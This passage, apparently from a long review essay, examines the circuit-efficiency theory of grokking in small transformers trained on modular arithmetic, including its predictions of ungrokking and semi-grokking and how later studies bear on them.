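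With only a handful of examples, memorising should be very efficient. This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, memorising and generalising must be equally efficient at some intermediate training-set size, called the critical dataset size, as long as the task has enough possible examples to reach it.

As an invented example, suppose that the rule requires a squared norm of 1,200 to reach a certain logit, whatever the size of the training set, and that memorising requires 0.8 per example. The two require the same norm at 1,500 examples. With 1,000 examples, memorising requires 800 and is more efficient than the rule, but with 3,000 it requires 2,400 and is less efficient.

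The same example shows why the strength of weight decay shouldn't change the value of D at which the two penalties are equal. The penalties are (λ/2) × 1,200 for the rule and (λ/2) × 0.8D for memorising. Setting them equal cancels λ and gives D = 1,500 again. Doubling the weight decay doubles both penalties, so it may change how soon the network switches circuits, but not which circuit has the smaller penalty.

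Stronger weight decay also makes a network settle at smaller logits, so this argument assumes that the two circuits are equally efficient at the same dataset size whatever the logit. This holds in the simulation, where both tables have the same κ. But if memorising in a real network needed a disproportionately large parameter norm to produce large logits, the critical size would shift with the weight decay. The prediction that it stays constant is therefore riskier than the cancellation of λ suggests.

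The critical dataset size differs from the smallest training set from which a network generalises in practice. Varma and colleagues put the critical size well below the smallest set on which anyone had demonstrated grokking, because networks take so long to generalise when data are scarce. Later papers have blurred this distinction. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, give the critical size as about 25% of the modular addition table, citing Varma's group among others, and define it as the amount of data below which networks do not generalise. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) calls it the mechanistic counterpart of a threshold in the fraction of the table used for training. A network can fail to generalise for reasons other than the relative efficiency of its circuits, so finding a training-set size below which networks don't generalise doesn't confirm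 the theory.

Even within the theory, there may be no single critical size. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" because a network's starting weights and how its training proceeds affect which circuits it learns.

### Four predictions and a test of the first

The theory led to four predictions:

- **P1.** As the training set grows, memorising becomes less efficient and generalising does not.
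- **P2.** If a network that has grokked trains further on a subset of its data, its final test accuracy should drop sharply once the subset is smaller than about the critical size.
- **P3.** That final accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay.
- **P4.** Near the critical size, a network may generalise late and only partly, which the theory allows but does not require.

To test P1, Varma and colleagues needed networks that only memorised and networks that only generalised. They used one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on completely random answers, which contain no rule to learn, and assumed that the whole norm went into memorising. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large parts of the real addition table and kept the networks whose outputs came almost entirely from the rule.

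They could recognise the rule because Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how these networks add. For inputs a and b, the network gives each possible answer c the score

z_c = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum covers a few frequencies k. At the correct answer every cosine equals 1, and at a wrong answer at least some of them are usually much smaller. There are 56 distinct frequencies. A network's complete output consists of 113 logits for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million numbers, and the rule can produce only combinations of 56 patterns in those numbers. These combinations form the trigonometric subspace. A network counted as purely generalising if more than 95% of the norm of its logits lay there.

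This measure tends to overstate the rule's share. A memorised answer to a real training example is also the correct answer, so part of it lies in the same subspace.

Varma and colleagues recorded the correct answer's logit, the parameter norm and the dataset size for each run. They varied the weight decay to get a range of norms, sorted the runs into six groups by logit, and compared the norms within each group across dataset sizes. As their training sets grew, networks trained on random answers needed larger norms to reach the same logit, while the norm of the generalising networks stayed flat. Some memorising networks were also more efficient than the generalising ones, which the theory requires for the two efficiencies to cross.

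The results varied a lot between random starts. In the raw data for generalising networks, a larger norm did not seem to produce a larger logit. The expected relationship appeared only among runs with the same start and dataset size but different weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that the rule has many versions, whose efficiency depends on which frequencies the network uses. AXRP host Daniel Filan found this surprising for such a simple task and asked why training would not find the most efficient version. Varma replied that other kinds of network also perform differently from different random starts, so training evidently does not always find the best solution.

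Memorising random answers may also differ from the memorising in a network that groks. In the real task, a + b and b + a have the same answer, so a network can memorise both at once, and Varma and colleagues note that some memorising works this way. Random answers usually differ for the two orders, which removes this shortcut and may make memorising look less efficient than it is. The generalising networks all had large training sets, so their flat curve is not direct evidence of how efficient the rule is near the critical size.

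### Where the theory came from and how risky P1 was

Shah suggested an early form of the efficiency idea in his 2021 newsletter, guessing that training could push the general solution to higher confidence than the memorised one. Pope (2022) disagreed in *Hypothesis*. He thought that networks memorise easily, and that general circuits come to dominate because more training examples reinforce them, with small circuits gradually merging into larger ones. Shah replied that grokking may occur only in tasks with just two solutions, memorising and the true rule. The 2023 theory kept that assumption.

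Shah also suggested a test in the comments on Pope's post. If his account was right, raising the learning rate once grokking had begun should speed up the rest of it in proportion. Tom Lieberum tried this, and a tenfold increase seemed to work on modular addition. No increase helped on permutations, and Shah concluded that his expectation had been wrong. He later also agreed with Pope that the network develops the rule gradually, rather than wandering until it happens upon the rule, as his own account had held.

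The comparison behind P1 came from Nanda and colleagues, and Shah described the 2023 paper by Varma and colleagues as basically an elaboration, formalisation and confirmation of Nanda and colleagues' theory. Davies and colleagues already had versions of all three ingredients. Varma and colleagues replaced the unexplained preference for the rule with efficiency, which they could measure. This let them ask what happens when the two circuits are equally efficient.

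P1 was therefore new as a measurement but not very risky. Someone who rejected the theory would still expect a network to need larger weights to memorise more random answers. The flat curve for generalising networks was a little less obvious, though it is to be expected if they all use the same rule. P1 mostly tests the theory's premise, which the other predictions depend on, so its failure would have badly damaged the theory. Its success makes the theory only somewhat more likely.

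Varma and colleagues say that tracking the two circuits during training was very useful in forming the theory. In one run, the network had memorised its data by step 200, when its norm peaked. By step 1,500 the norm had fallen and the rule contributed more to the correct logit than memorising did. Test loss began to fall at about step 3,500. Measurements like these already suggested that the rule was more efficient at one dataset size. The new claim in P1 was about how efficiency changes with dataset size.

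### The expected power law

In the simulation, a circuit's logit is proportional to its norm raised to the power κ. With κ at 1.2, doubling the norm multiplies the logit by about 2.3. The researchers at first expected real circuits to follow a similar power law. After the paper came out, Shah wrote that basically all their evidence, including the measurements for P1, seemed to falsify this. He added that they might have failed to control for something, or that networks trained on random answers might differ from the memorising part of a network that groks.

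None of the paper's four predictions involves this law, so counting four successes out of four makes the theory's record look better than it was. The four predictions could hold without the law, because they concern only the direction of an effect, a sharp change or the absence of a dependence. But because the law failed, researchers had no reliable way to calculate numbers from the theory. On AXRP, Varma first said that the theory could predict the exact dataset size at which ungrokking happens, but when Filan questioned this, Varma agreed that it could not. Researchers have to find the critical size by experiment.

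Varma proposed one way to make a numerical prediction from the theory. If logits grow slowly enough with the norm, a network should still memorise a little even with plenty of data, leaving a small gap between its training and test performance. He said that this gap exists and that its size could be predicted for any training set from the measured efficiencies. That would be a much riskier test than P1, because the predicted size could be wrong by any amount.

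### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that grokking can occur without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' best-known run. They think this makes the explanation incomplete but not wrong. They suggest that something else, such as the implicit regularisation of gradient descent, probably also favours the generalising circuit, and that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of this effect and that of weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows as weight decay weakens but does not always disappear.

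This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory more flexible because an unspecified second effect could account for almost any run without weight decay. On AXRP, Varma listed other possible meanings of efficiency, including using fewer parameters and being robust to interference from other circuits. Filan suggested finding a network that groks without weight decay and testing whether it loses its test accuracy on small enough subsets of the data. Varma agreed that the theory predicts this, but cautioned that dataset size might be the wrong thing to vary for some kinds of efficiency.

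In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced many networks' failure to grok without weight decay to rounding errors. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves it at 1. Once the correct logit leads the others by about 16, the computer therefore rounds the correct answer's probability to exactly 1. The loss on that example becomes zero, the correct answer no longer contributes to the gradient, and the network can stop learning before it has generalised.

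Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly and so avoids these errors. Networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 then grokked without regularisation, while their weight norm rose substantially. With ordinary softmax, the same networks stayed at chance. They also found that once a network fits its data, the gradient mostly scales up the existing logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. When they removed that part of the gradient, the network generalised without a long period of overfitting.

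These results weaken one argument for circuit efficiency. A network without weight decay may fail to grok because it has stopped learning, rather than because nothing favours the rule. The results also suggest that part of the delay comes from training effort wasted on scaling up logits, which is not one of the three ingredients.

The rising norm is less of a problem than it seems, because efficiency depends on the size of the logits relative to the norm, and a network can become more efficient while both increase. Some of the research on implicit regularisation that Varma and colleagues cite describes how, in certain networks, gradient descent gradually favours weights that separate the correct answer from the others by the widest margin for their norm. If this happened in the runs without regularisation, the networks that generalised should produce larger logits than memorising networks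 of the same norm. Researchers could check this with the method used for P1.

Singh and colleagues go further and say that their experiments refute the link between grokking and weight decay. They trained small transformers to imitate a teacher network that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. These students generalised from as little as 20% of the addition table without weight decay, while their norms rose. But a teacher's outputs contain information that the training examples alone do not. When networks trained on 30% of the table without a teacher, only those with weight decay grokked within 15,000 steps. The results therefore show only that weight decay is unnecessary when a teacher helps.

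Circuit efficiency can also account for a result that did not fit the idea of a target norm. When Truong and colleagues held the norm above its usual value, their networks still generalised, but later. A network with a fixed norm can still lower its loss by shifting norm from the memorising circuit to the one that computes the rule, because the latter produces larger logits for the same norm. At a high norm the logits are already large and little loss is left to remove, so this shift would be slow. This explanation came after the result, but it implies that the correct logits on the training data should rise as a network with a fixed norm generalises.

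## Ungrokking: losing generalisation after training on less data

If weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, removing training data should reverse grokking. Suppose a network that has learned the rule for modular addition continues training on only a small part of the addition table. Below the critical dataset size, memorising those few examples requires a smaller parameter norm than applying the rule. The network should therefore replace the rule with memorised answers, and its accuracy on the rest of the table should collapse. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking, and as far as they knew, nobody had reported it before.

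The prediction is odd because, when the data shrink, the network already gets every remaining example right, and the rule it learned works on those examples as well as it did before.

### Why the fall should be sharp and weight decay should not matter

The theory also predicts that final test accuracy will drop abruptly when the dataset is smaller than about the critical size (P2), and that it will not depend on weight decay strength (P3).

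Both follow from the formula for how the best solution divides its weight between circuits. Take the invented numbers used earlier, where the rule needs a squared norm of 1,200 and memorising needs 0.8 per example, so that the critical size is 1,500. With κ at 1.2, as in the simulation, the formula gives

memorising weight / rule weight = (1,500 / D)^1.5

| Examples in the subset (D) | Rule's share of the weight | Answer on an unseen pair |
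|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 74% | Right |
| 1,800 | 57% | Right |
| 1,500 | 50% | Tie |
| 1,200 | 42% | Wrong |
| 500 | 16% | Wrong |

The weight moves gradually from one circuit to the other, but the answer depends only on which circuit produces the larger logit, so it flips at a training set size of 1,500. In a real network, memorised answers would interfere with some unseen pairs more than others, so accuracy would fall over a range of training set sizes. Weight decay doesn't appear in the formula, which is the basis for P3.

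The formula describes the best solution, but a network that starts with the rule might not reach it. If κ is above 2, adding a little memorising raises the penalty by more than weakening the rule by the same amount lowers it. The network can then stay with the rule even when memorising everything would give a lower penalty. Ungrokking therefore requires both a difference in efficiency and a path from the rule circuit to the memorising circuit.

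### The retraining experiment

Varma and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on all 12,769 addition problems modulo 113 until it answered them perfectly, then continued training it on a subset. One sweep used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 problems, each about 25% larger than the last, with ten random seeds per size. The largest subset was less than 12% of the full set.

On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. On subsets of about 800 to 1,000 pairs, some runs settled at a test accuracy of around 70%. The curves of final accuracy against subset size almost perfectly overlapped for a range of weight decays.

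Using several seeds matters here because a single run showing ungrokking would have been weak evidence. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports that changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of rounding errors, changed whether a tiny transformer grokked in 49 of 300 paired runs.

Shah gave a useful control in an online discussion of the paper. Grokked networks that kept training on the same data did not ungrok, even when the researchers trained them for much longer than they had taken to grok. The smaller training set, rather than the extra training, therefore seems to have caused the fall. (A different late collapse, on unchanged data and without weight decay, is the subject of *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026).)

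Varma and colleagues also found evidence that memorising replaced the rule, as the theory requires. They split the correct answer's logit into a part from the rule and a part from memorising, and compared runs with similar parameter norms. The ratio of the rule's part to the memorising part rose steadily over six orders of magnitude as subset size increased. Their method tends to count some memorising as part of the rule's contribution, but that bias is unlikely to produce such a large and regular trend.

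A weakness of this set-up is that the network first trains on the whole table. It has no unseen examples at that stage, so strictly speaking it never groks, and every "test" pair in the second stage was a training example in the first. The theory still covers this case, because its prediction depends only on which circuit the network has when the training set shrinks. A cleaner test would train on perhaps 40% of the table, wait for the network to grok, reduce the data, and then measure accuracy on pairs it had never trained on.

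The evidence for P2 is also incomplete. P2 predicts that accuracy falls around the critical size, where the two circuits are equally efficient. The experiment shows a steep fall, but not that it happens around that size. The theory can't be used to calculate the size, and the paper doesn't compare the fall with the point where the efficiencies measured for P1 cross.

It is also unclear whether the drop is a "phase transition", as Varma and colleagues call it. Among runs with similar norms, test accuracy changed smoothly with subset size. In physics, a phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this idea to ordinary grokking, with the modulus as the system size, and their results strongly disfavoured a smooth crossover. Nobody seems to have done the same for ungrokking, though it would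 only require repeating the experiment with several moduli.

### Nine more tasks

Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and permutations, training for 100,000 steps on each subset. Test accuracy often fell to nearly zero. For most tasks, it fell at the same subset size regardless of weight decay. The paper does not explain the exceptions.

Some runs may have needed more time. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.01 takes about 69,000 steps to halve an unused weight, so a network could still be partway through losing the rule after 100,000 steps. Alternatively, the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient might depend on how large their logits are, which would be a real failure of P3. Longer runs could distinguish these possibilities, because the curves should converge if the runs were just too short.

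### Is this catastrophic forgetting under a new name?

Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, long before anyone studied grokking. A network that trains on new data or a new task abruptly loses much of what it had learned. In a typical example from *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026), a model fine-tuned on one set of medical images and then on another lost more than half of its performance on the first. Catastrophic forgetting also happens in grokked networks. When Singh and colleagues took a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 and trained it on addition modulo 107, it quickly learned the new task and almost immediately lost the old one.

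Varma and colleagues accept that ungrokking is a special case of catastrophic forgetting. They argue that their theory adds three predictions: ungrokking should occur when examples are removed and none are added, it should have a sharp threshold, and its extent should not depend on weight decay.

In the usual account of catastrophic forgetting, new examples overwrite what the network learned from old ones, but this experiment only removes examples. Weight decay may erode whatever the current data no longer support, but the remaining examples still support the rule, since the network uses it to answer them. Weight decay can therefore explain the loss only if the network also has a more efficient way to answer those examples, as the efficiency theory proposes.

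Still, the network lost answers it had once trained on, so "forgetting" is a fair description. The theory explains why this happened even though the network had nothing new to learn.

The sharp threshold is weaker evidence. Anyone who expected a network to keep the rule on a large subset and lose it on a tiny one would expect a change somewhere in between. Accuracy also tends to make gradual changes look abrupt, because it depends only on which answer scores highest. Earlier experiments had also found steep data thresholds in networks trained from scratch.

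P3 is the most distinctive and the riskiest of the three claims, because weight decay affects almost everything else about grokking. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, strengthening weight decay raised the share of runs that grokked from 20% to 90%, and strengthening it further cut the share to zero. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) treats it as the setting that moves a network between memorising, generalising and collapsing. Both studies came after the prediction, but Power and colleagues had already shown in 2022 how much weight decay improved generalisation.

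The theory predicts that stronger weight decay will neither protect the rule nor make the network forget more. Without the theory, either effect would have seemed plausible, because stronger weight decay usually helps networks generalise but also shrinks weights faster. The overlap is most informative in the steep part of the curves, because at the extremes every network would score close to 0% or 100% anyway.

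P3 is about what eventually happens to a network that has already learned the rule. The later studies of weight decay don't contradict it, because their networks started without the rule and trained for a limited time. Those studies show how weight decay affects whether and how soon a network learns the rule.

P3 is only reasonable, though, for weight decays that leave the network able to fit its training set. Manir and Rupa found that doubling weight decay beyond its best value stopped one kind of network from fitting even its training data within 60,000 steps. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), which maps 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for addition modulo 23, includes a "forgetting" category for networks that fit their training data and then stop fitting it. In one example, training accuracy peaked at 95% and ended at 20%. P3 also requires some weight decay, since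 without any the theory needs another pressure towards efficient circuits.

### Why the threshold depends on where training starts

Grokked networks settled at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to end up at a similar accuracy. If the critical size depended only on which circuit is more efficient, it would be the same whether a network had already learned the rule or started from random weights. The difference is one reason Varma and colleagues consider the critical size oversimplified.

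The gap may come from hysteresis, where a system's state depends on its history as well as its current conditions. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied hysteresis in three-layer linear networks. From random weights, a network found the better of two solutions in about 10 epochs. When it started from the worse solution with the same regularisation, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before random variation between training batches pushed it out.

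Their penalty has the same form as the one in the circuit-efficiency simulation, with the number of layers in place of κ. Three layers therefore correspond to a κ of 3, where a network can get stuck with the less efficient circuit. If this also happens in transformers, networks that start with the rule would keep it even when trained on somewhat fewer pairs than the true critical size, and networks that start by memorising would keep memorising even when trained on somewhat more. The critical size would then lie between 800 and 2,000 pairs.

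One result suggests that getting stuck (hysteresis) is not the whole explanation. In all the runs that Varma and colleagues checked, networks that started with the rule reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. On the smallest subsets both should end up memorising, so hysteresis alone would give them similar losses. Starting with the rule apparently helps training find a better solution, even when the network later loses the rule. The researchers therefore retrained grokked networks to find out where training on a small dataset would end, which was much faster than training from scratch.

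### Training below the threshold

No independent group seems to have published a repeat of the retraining experiment. Some later papers use "ungrokking" to mean other things. Huang and colleagues apply it to networks trained from scratch on too little data, which memorise and never generalise. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls individual training examples "locally ungrokked" if a language model still has much to learn about them. Neither use involves a network that generalised and then lost that ability when retrained on less data.

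Huang and colleagues found that wider networks generalised from less data, which they interpret as a smaller critical dataset size. If they are right, wider networks should also keep the rule when trained further on smaller subsets, which could be tested. Shah expected larger networks to ungrok in much the same way, though perhaps at a different dataset size.

Singh and colleagues used a grokked teacher to train students that generalised from 20% of the table for modulus 107. Networks without a teacher failed to generalise from the same fraction in 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. The students' success might seem to contradict the claim that networks memorise rather than generalise when data are scarce.

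But 20% of that table is about 2,300 pairs, more than twice the number at which grokked networks lost much of their accuracy in the 2023 experiment. At that size the rule may well be more efficient than memorising, and networks trained from scratch may just take too long to find it. A teacher could help them find it sooner. Even the smallest amount of data in the 2025 study, 10% of the table or about 1,100 pairs, is slightly above the range where ungrokking set in for modulus 113. A direct test would be to train a student on a few hundred pairs, remove the teacher once the student had generalised, and check whether the student kept the rule.

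The number of examples may also be the wrong quantity for other tasks. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) trains networks on basic facts, such as "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth's employer is a bakery", and on facts inferred from them, such as where Ann's mother works. A network that memorises has to store every fact of both kinds, whereas one that reasons stores each basic fact at most twice and works out the rest. Reasoning therefore becomes more efficient than memorising as the ratio of inferred to basic facts rises. Enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio did not speed up grokking. This account suggests a new and fairly risky prediction, that removing only inferred facts should eventually cause ungrokking, while removing both kinds in proportion should not.

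### A related loss in language models

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, found that a small language model can lose a grammatical rule during ordinary training, even when no one removes any data. Their 11.5-million-parameter model, trained on web text, learned to continue prompts such as "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". It was right on 94% of test prompts with girls' names by step 925, but on almost none by step 3,500. "He" is more common in the web text overall, and the model's general tendency to predict it came to outweigh the rule. The rule survived in all nine runs on a collection of simple stories in which girls' names and "she" often appear together.

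The same rise and fall occurred in the smaller models of Pythia, a public family of language models, but had disappeared by 410 million parameters. This is the closest thing to ungrokking reported in language models, but it doesn't test the circuit-efficiency theory, because the models replaced the rule with a common word pattern rather than memorised examples, and the training data did not shrink.

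When Li and Sreedhar edited the stories, weakening the evidence for the rule was not enough to destroy it. Changing about 44% of the supporting uses of "she" to "he" left the rule in place in all three runs, and changing all of them destroyed it in all three. For a second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", the decline was gradual:

| Share of supporting examples changed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
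| 0% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 67% | 49% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% |

These edits add contradictory examples, so a gradual decline here doesn't count against P2.

Li and Sreedhar recorded their predictions before seeing the relevant data. Of the 42 predictions, 22 succeeded, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. The failures included both ranking predictions from their theory of a critical frequency, the point at which a rule has just enough support to survive. Like the circuit-efficiency theory, their theory predicted the general direction correctly but could not predict where the boundary lay.

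They also tried to save the pronoun rule by adding supporting sentences to the web text. Even when these sentences were three times as dense as in the stories, the rule did not survive in any run that passed their checks. For modular addition, the efficiency theory implies that an ungrokked network should recover the rule if it is trained on the whole table again, because memorising would again be less efficient than using the rule. Varma and colleagues did not report trying this.

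## Semi-grokking: delayed generalisation that stops partway

In the ungrokking experiments, the training set was small enough for memorising to become more efficient than applying the rule. At the critical size, the two are about equally efficient, so weight decay only weakly favours either. Varma and colleagues thought that a network trained near this size might generalise late and only partly, which they called semi-grokking. They found it in at least 6 of 200 training runs, one of which ended at 83% test accuracy.

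### Two outcomes that the theory allows

Near the critical size, training might select one circuit and drop the other. It might always keep the memorising circuit because the network learns that one first, or the choice might depend on the random starting weights. In both cases, each run would either grok or fail to grok.

Alternatively, the network might keep a mixture of memorisation and the rule. Memorised answers would then override the rule on some unseen pairs but not on others, so test accuracy would stop rising partway. The rise would still come late, as in ordinary grokking, because the network would memorise first.

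In the simplified model, the growth rate κ determines which of these outcomes occurs. Two equally efficient circuits share the weight equally when κ is below 2, but one of them gets all of it when κ is above 2. Nobody knows what value of κ fits a transformer, or whether any single value does, because real circuits did not follow the expected power law.

P4 therefore holds that the final network should consist either of the more efficient circuit alone or of roughly equal parts of both circuits, and that semi-grokking should appear in the second case. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that semi-grokking is "not strictly implied" by their theory, although their abstract lists it among four confirmed predictions. Later summaries tend to omit this qualification. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes both ungrokking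 and semi-grokking as confirmed predictions of the efficiency account.

The qualification makes semi-grokking a weaker test of the theory. The reader in the earlier worked example gives the theory a probability of 0.2. If semi-grokking has a 0.1 chance of appearing when the theory is false and a 0.9 chance when it is true, finding it would raise the reader's confidence to about 0.69, and failing to find it would lower that confidence to about 0.03. If the qualification reduces the 0.9 to 0.5, the reader's confidence would rise only to about 0.56 or fall only to about 0.12.

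Even the 0.1 may be too low, because circuit efficiency is not the only theory that allows middling accuracy near a data threshold. In the representation-learning theory of Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, which Varma and colleagues say does not explain semi-grokking, a training set slightly too small to determine the whole arrangement of the embeddings could still determine part of it, and the network would get some unseen sums right.

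### A search through 200 runs

Semi-grokking is hard to find, partly because the delay before generalisation grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks towards the critical size.

Another is that circuit efficiency varies between random seeds, so every run has its own critical size.

Accuracy also depends very steeply on the balance between the circuits, which in turn depends steeply on the amount of data. In the ungrokking experiment, 10% more examples multiplied the ratio of the rule's logit to the memorised logit by about 2.7 on average. If a run's critical size differs slightly from the estimate, the run will probably miss the range that gives middling accuracy.

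To deal with this, Varma and colleagues trained many networks on slightly more data than their best estimate of the typical critical size. They hoped that in a few runs the rule would be unusually inefficient, or memorising unusually efficient, so that the two would be equally efficient. They used 20 training-set sizes evenly spaced from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, or about 12% to 16% of the addition table modulo 113, with ten seeds for each.

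In the run that ended at 83%, test accuracy spiked several times before settling, and training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. Varma and colleagues did not explain either pattern. They ran the search only on modular addition because it required so much computation.

Six runs out of 200 are enough to show that a network can stay at middling accuracy for a long time after fitting its training data. Searching many runs is a reasonable way to find a rare effect, especially since the theory indicated where to look and the paper gives the total number of runs. But the six runs do not show how common semi-grokking is, partly because the paper states no cut-off for "clear" semi-grokking. They also do not show that it is most common near the critical size. Testing that would require a similar search at larger and smaller sizes.

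There is little direct evidence that these networks contained a balanced mixture, either. When Varma and colleagues split the correct answer's logit between the two circuits in semi-grokking runs, the memorised part was large and negative on the training examples, as if memorisation had made the correct answers less likely. They think the cause is their method's bias towards the rule. That is plausible, but a biased measurement can't confirm the roughly equal proportions in P4.

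### Plateaus that ended

Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, and then generalised fully. Varma and colleagues call this transient semi-grokking. They picked out one such run, with 1,532 training examples, to examine in detail:

| Epoch | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 million | Test accuracy rose to about 55% |
| 8 to 18 million | Accuracy stayed at about 55% |
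| 18 million | The parameter norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100% |
| 32 million | Test loss rose, for unknown reasons |

Something in training must have kept the memorised answers in place during the plateau, as the idea of a balance between circuits implies. Weight decay acting alone would have removed them well within ten million steps. At the paper's standard settings, it halves an unused weight about every 700 steps, which is more than 14,000 times over ten million steps. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch.

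But the balance between memorising and the rule did not last. Varma and colleagues suggest that more efficient versions of the rule take longer to learn. On this account, the network first learned a version about as efficient as memorising, which kept accuracy at 55%, and later learned a better version that replaced memorising. The norm dropped suddenly, as it should when a network switches to a more efficient circuit.

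The explanation came after the result, and it complicates the original theory. The theory assumes only two distinct groups of circuits, whereas the explanation involves a series of rules, each slightly more efficient and slightly slower to learn than the last, which looks more like a continuum.

It also casts doubt on the six successes. Varma and colleagues guess that with longer training, many of the semi-grokking runs would have grokked fully, and many that had not generalised at all would have done so at least partly. If plateaus can last ten million epochs, a few of 200 runs stopped at some fixed point will probably be on a plateau, so the six successes could be temporary. P4 is about networks at convergence, when further training no longer changes them, and the search did not establish that any of the six had converged.

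Ersoy and Wiesner offer another explanation for plateaus. They argue that a network can get stuck once for each feature it has yet to learn, so grokking should happen in stages. They started a linear network with no features learned. It took more than 7,000 epochs to learn the first of two features, then got stuck again, and needed more than 10,000 epochs in total to learn both. The resulting curve resembles those from the runs with several plateaus.

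However, their networks escape the plateaus because of random variation between training batches, and the waiting time grows exponentially with batch size. Varma and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, which removes that variation. Their networks must have left the plateaus some other way, perhaps through instabilities in the optimiser or by slowly strengthening a better circuit.

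### Two estimates of the critical size

A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to finish at about 70% test accuracy, at least twice as many as networks that started with the rule. Final accuracy also changed smoothly with the amount of data for the retrained networks, but not for those trained from scratch. This is another reason Varma and colleagues consider the critical size oversimplified.

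The mismatch is a bigger problem for semi-grokking than for ungrokking. Networks that started with the rule reached a lower training loss on sets of up to 1,494 examples, and the search for semi-grokking began at 1,500. At least at the lower end of the search range, there was almost certainly a better solution than those the semi-grokked networks found. These networks were probably balanced between memorising and an inferior version of the rule, rather than between the best circuits of each kind.

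Hysteresis is a poor explanation for the gap because it fits badly with semi-grokking. In the simplified model, a network can get trapped with the worse circuit only if κ is above 2, but a lasting mixture requires κ to be below 2, so no single value of κ can produce both. The idea that better versions of the rule are slow to learn avoids this conflict, but it implies that many of the plateaus are temporary.

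The retrained networks are arguably better evidence for stable mixtures, because some settled at middling accuracy despite starting with an efficient rule. Varma and colleagues see their ungrokking results on nine other tasks as some support for semi-grokking on those tasks too. But the retrained networks lost part of an ability they already had, so they show that a mixture can last, but not that a network can reach one through delayed generalisation.

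A stronger test would train two networks on the same examples, one starting from random weights and one that has already learned the rule. If both settled at the same middling accuracy and the same training loss, the mixture would very likely be the end point of training rather than a temporary stage.

### Later sightings and negative results

Huang and colleagues say their experiments verify semi-grokking. Their transformers with a hidden size of 64 reached partial accuracy on modular addition when trained on 2,000 to 3,000 examples. The range of training-set sizes that gave partial accuracy was about 1,000 examples wide at every hidden size they considered.

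These accuracies are averages over 11 seeds, so 55% could mean that all 11 networks reached 55%, or that six generalised perfectly and five failed. Huang and colleagues also show a single run, with a hidden size of 32 and 3,000 examples, that paused at several intermediate accuracies, so at least one network did generalise partway. They think such pauses reflect repeated shifts between memorising and generalising, whereas Varma and colleagues attribute them to successively better versions of the rule. If Varma and colleagues are right, the parameter norm should usually drop each time accuracy steps up.

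In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, by contrast, individual runs showed little intermediate behaviour. Tiny transformers were trained on sums and products of four digits, with answers modulo 7 to 10. Nearly every run stayed close to chance with too little data and came close to perfect accuracy with enough. With intermediate amounts, only some seeds generalised. For one task with modulus 10, four out of ten seeds succeeded with 2,000 examples. This looks like selection of one circuit, which the efficiency theory also allows.

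The experiment was not designed to find semi-grokking, though. Runs lasted at most 1,500 epochs, and any network whose best test accuracy reached 70% counted as having grokked, so the 83% run would have counted as full grokking.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses two-layer networks mathematically and also suggests that training selects either a memorising or a generalising solution, rather than a stable mixture of the two. Near the boundary between memorising and generalising, a region Tian calls semi-grokking, both kinds of solution can be stable, and the learning rate affects which one training finds. When trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 127, networks with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 found solutions that generalised, while one with a learning rate of 0.005 did not.

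Most later experiments are too short to find semi-grokking of the original kind. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) also uses addition modulo 113, but with at least 25% of the table and at most 40,000 epochs. The run with 1,532 examples began to generalise only after about 8 million epochs. Singh and colleagues tested their threshold of about 25% of the table with runs of up to 30,000 epochs, but the 1,532-example run generalised perfectly from 12% of the table after about 18 million epochs.

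Even much longer runs can be misleading if researchers check only whether accuracy has stopped changing. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of networks' embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use. The rank kept falling for tens of thousands of steps after the networks had generalised. In some runs it levelled off and then, much later, fell again. At one setting, the network generalised only partly and its rank stayed at about 42, while a network with a slightly larger weight norm generalised fully and its rank fell to about 12. Truong excludes the partial case from the main comparisons and does not present it as semi-grokking. Measuring the effective rank of the six semi-grokked networks could show whether they were still changing internally while their test accuracy stayed the same, although a steady rank would not prove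 that they had converged.

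## Late collapse of test accuracy: misgrokking predicted, anti-grokking observed

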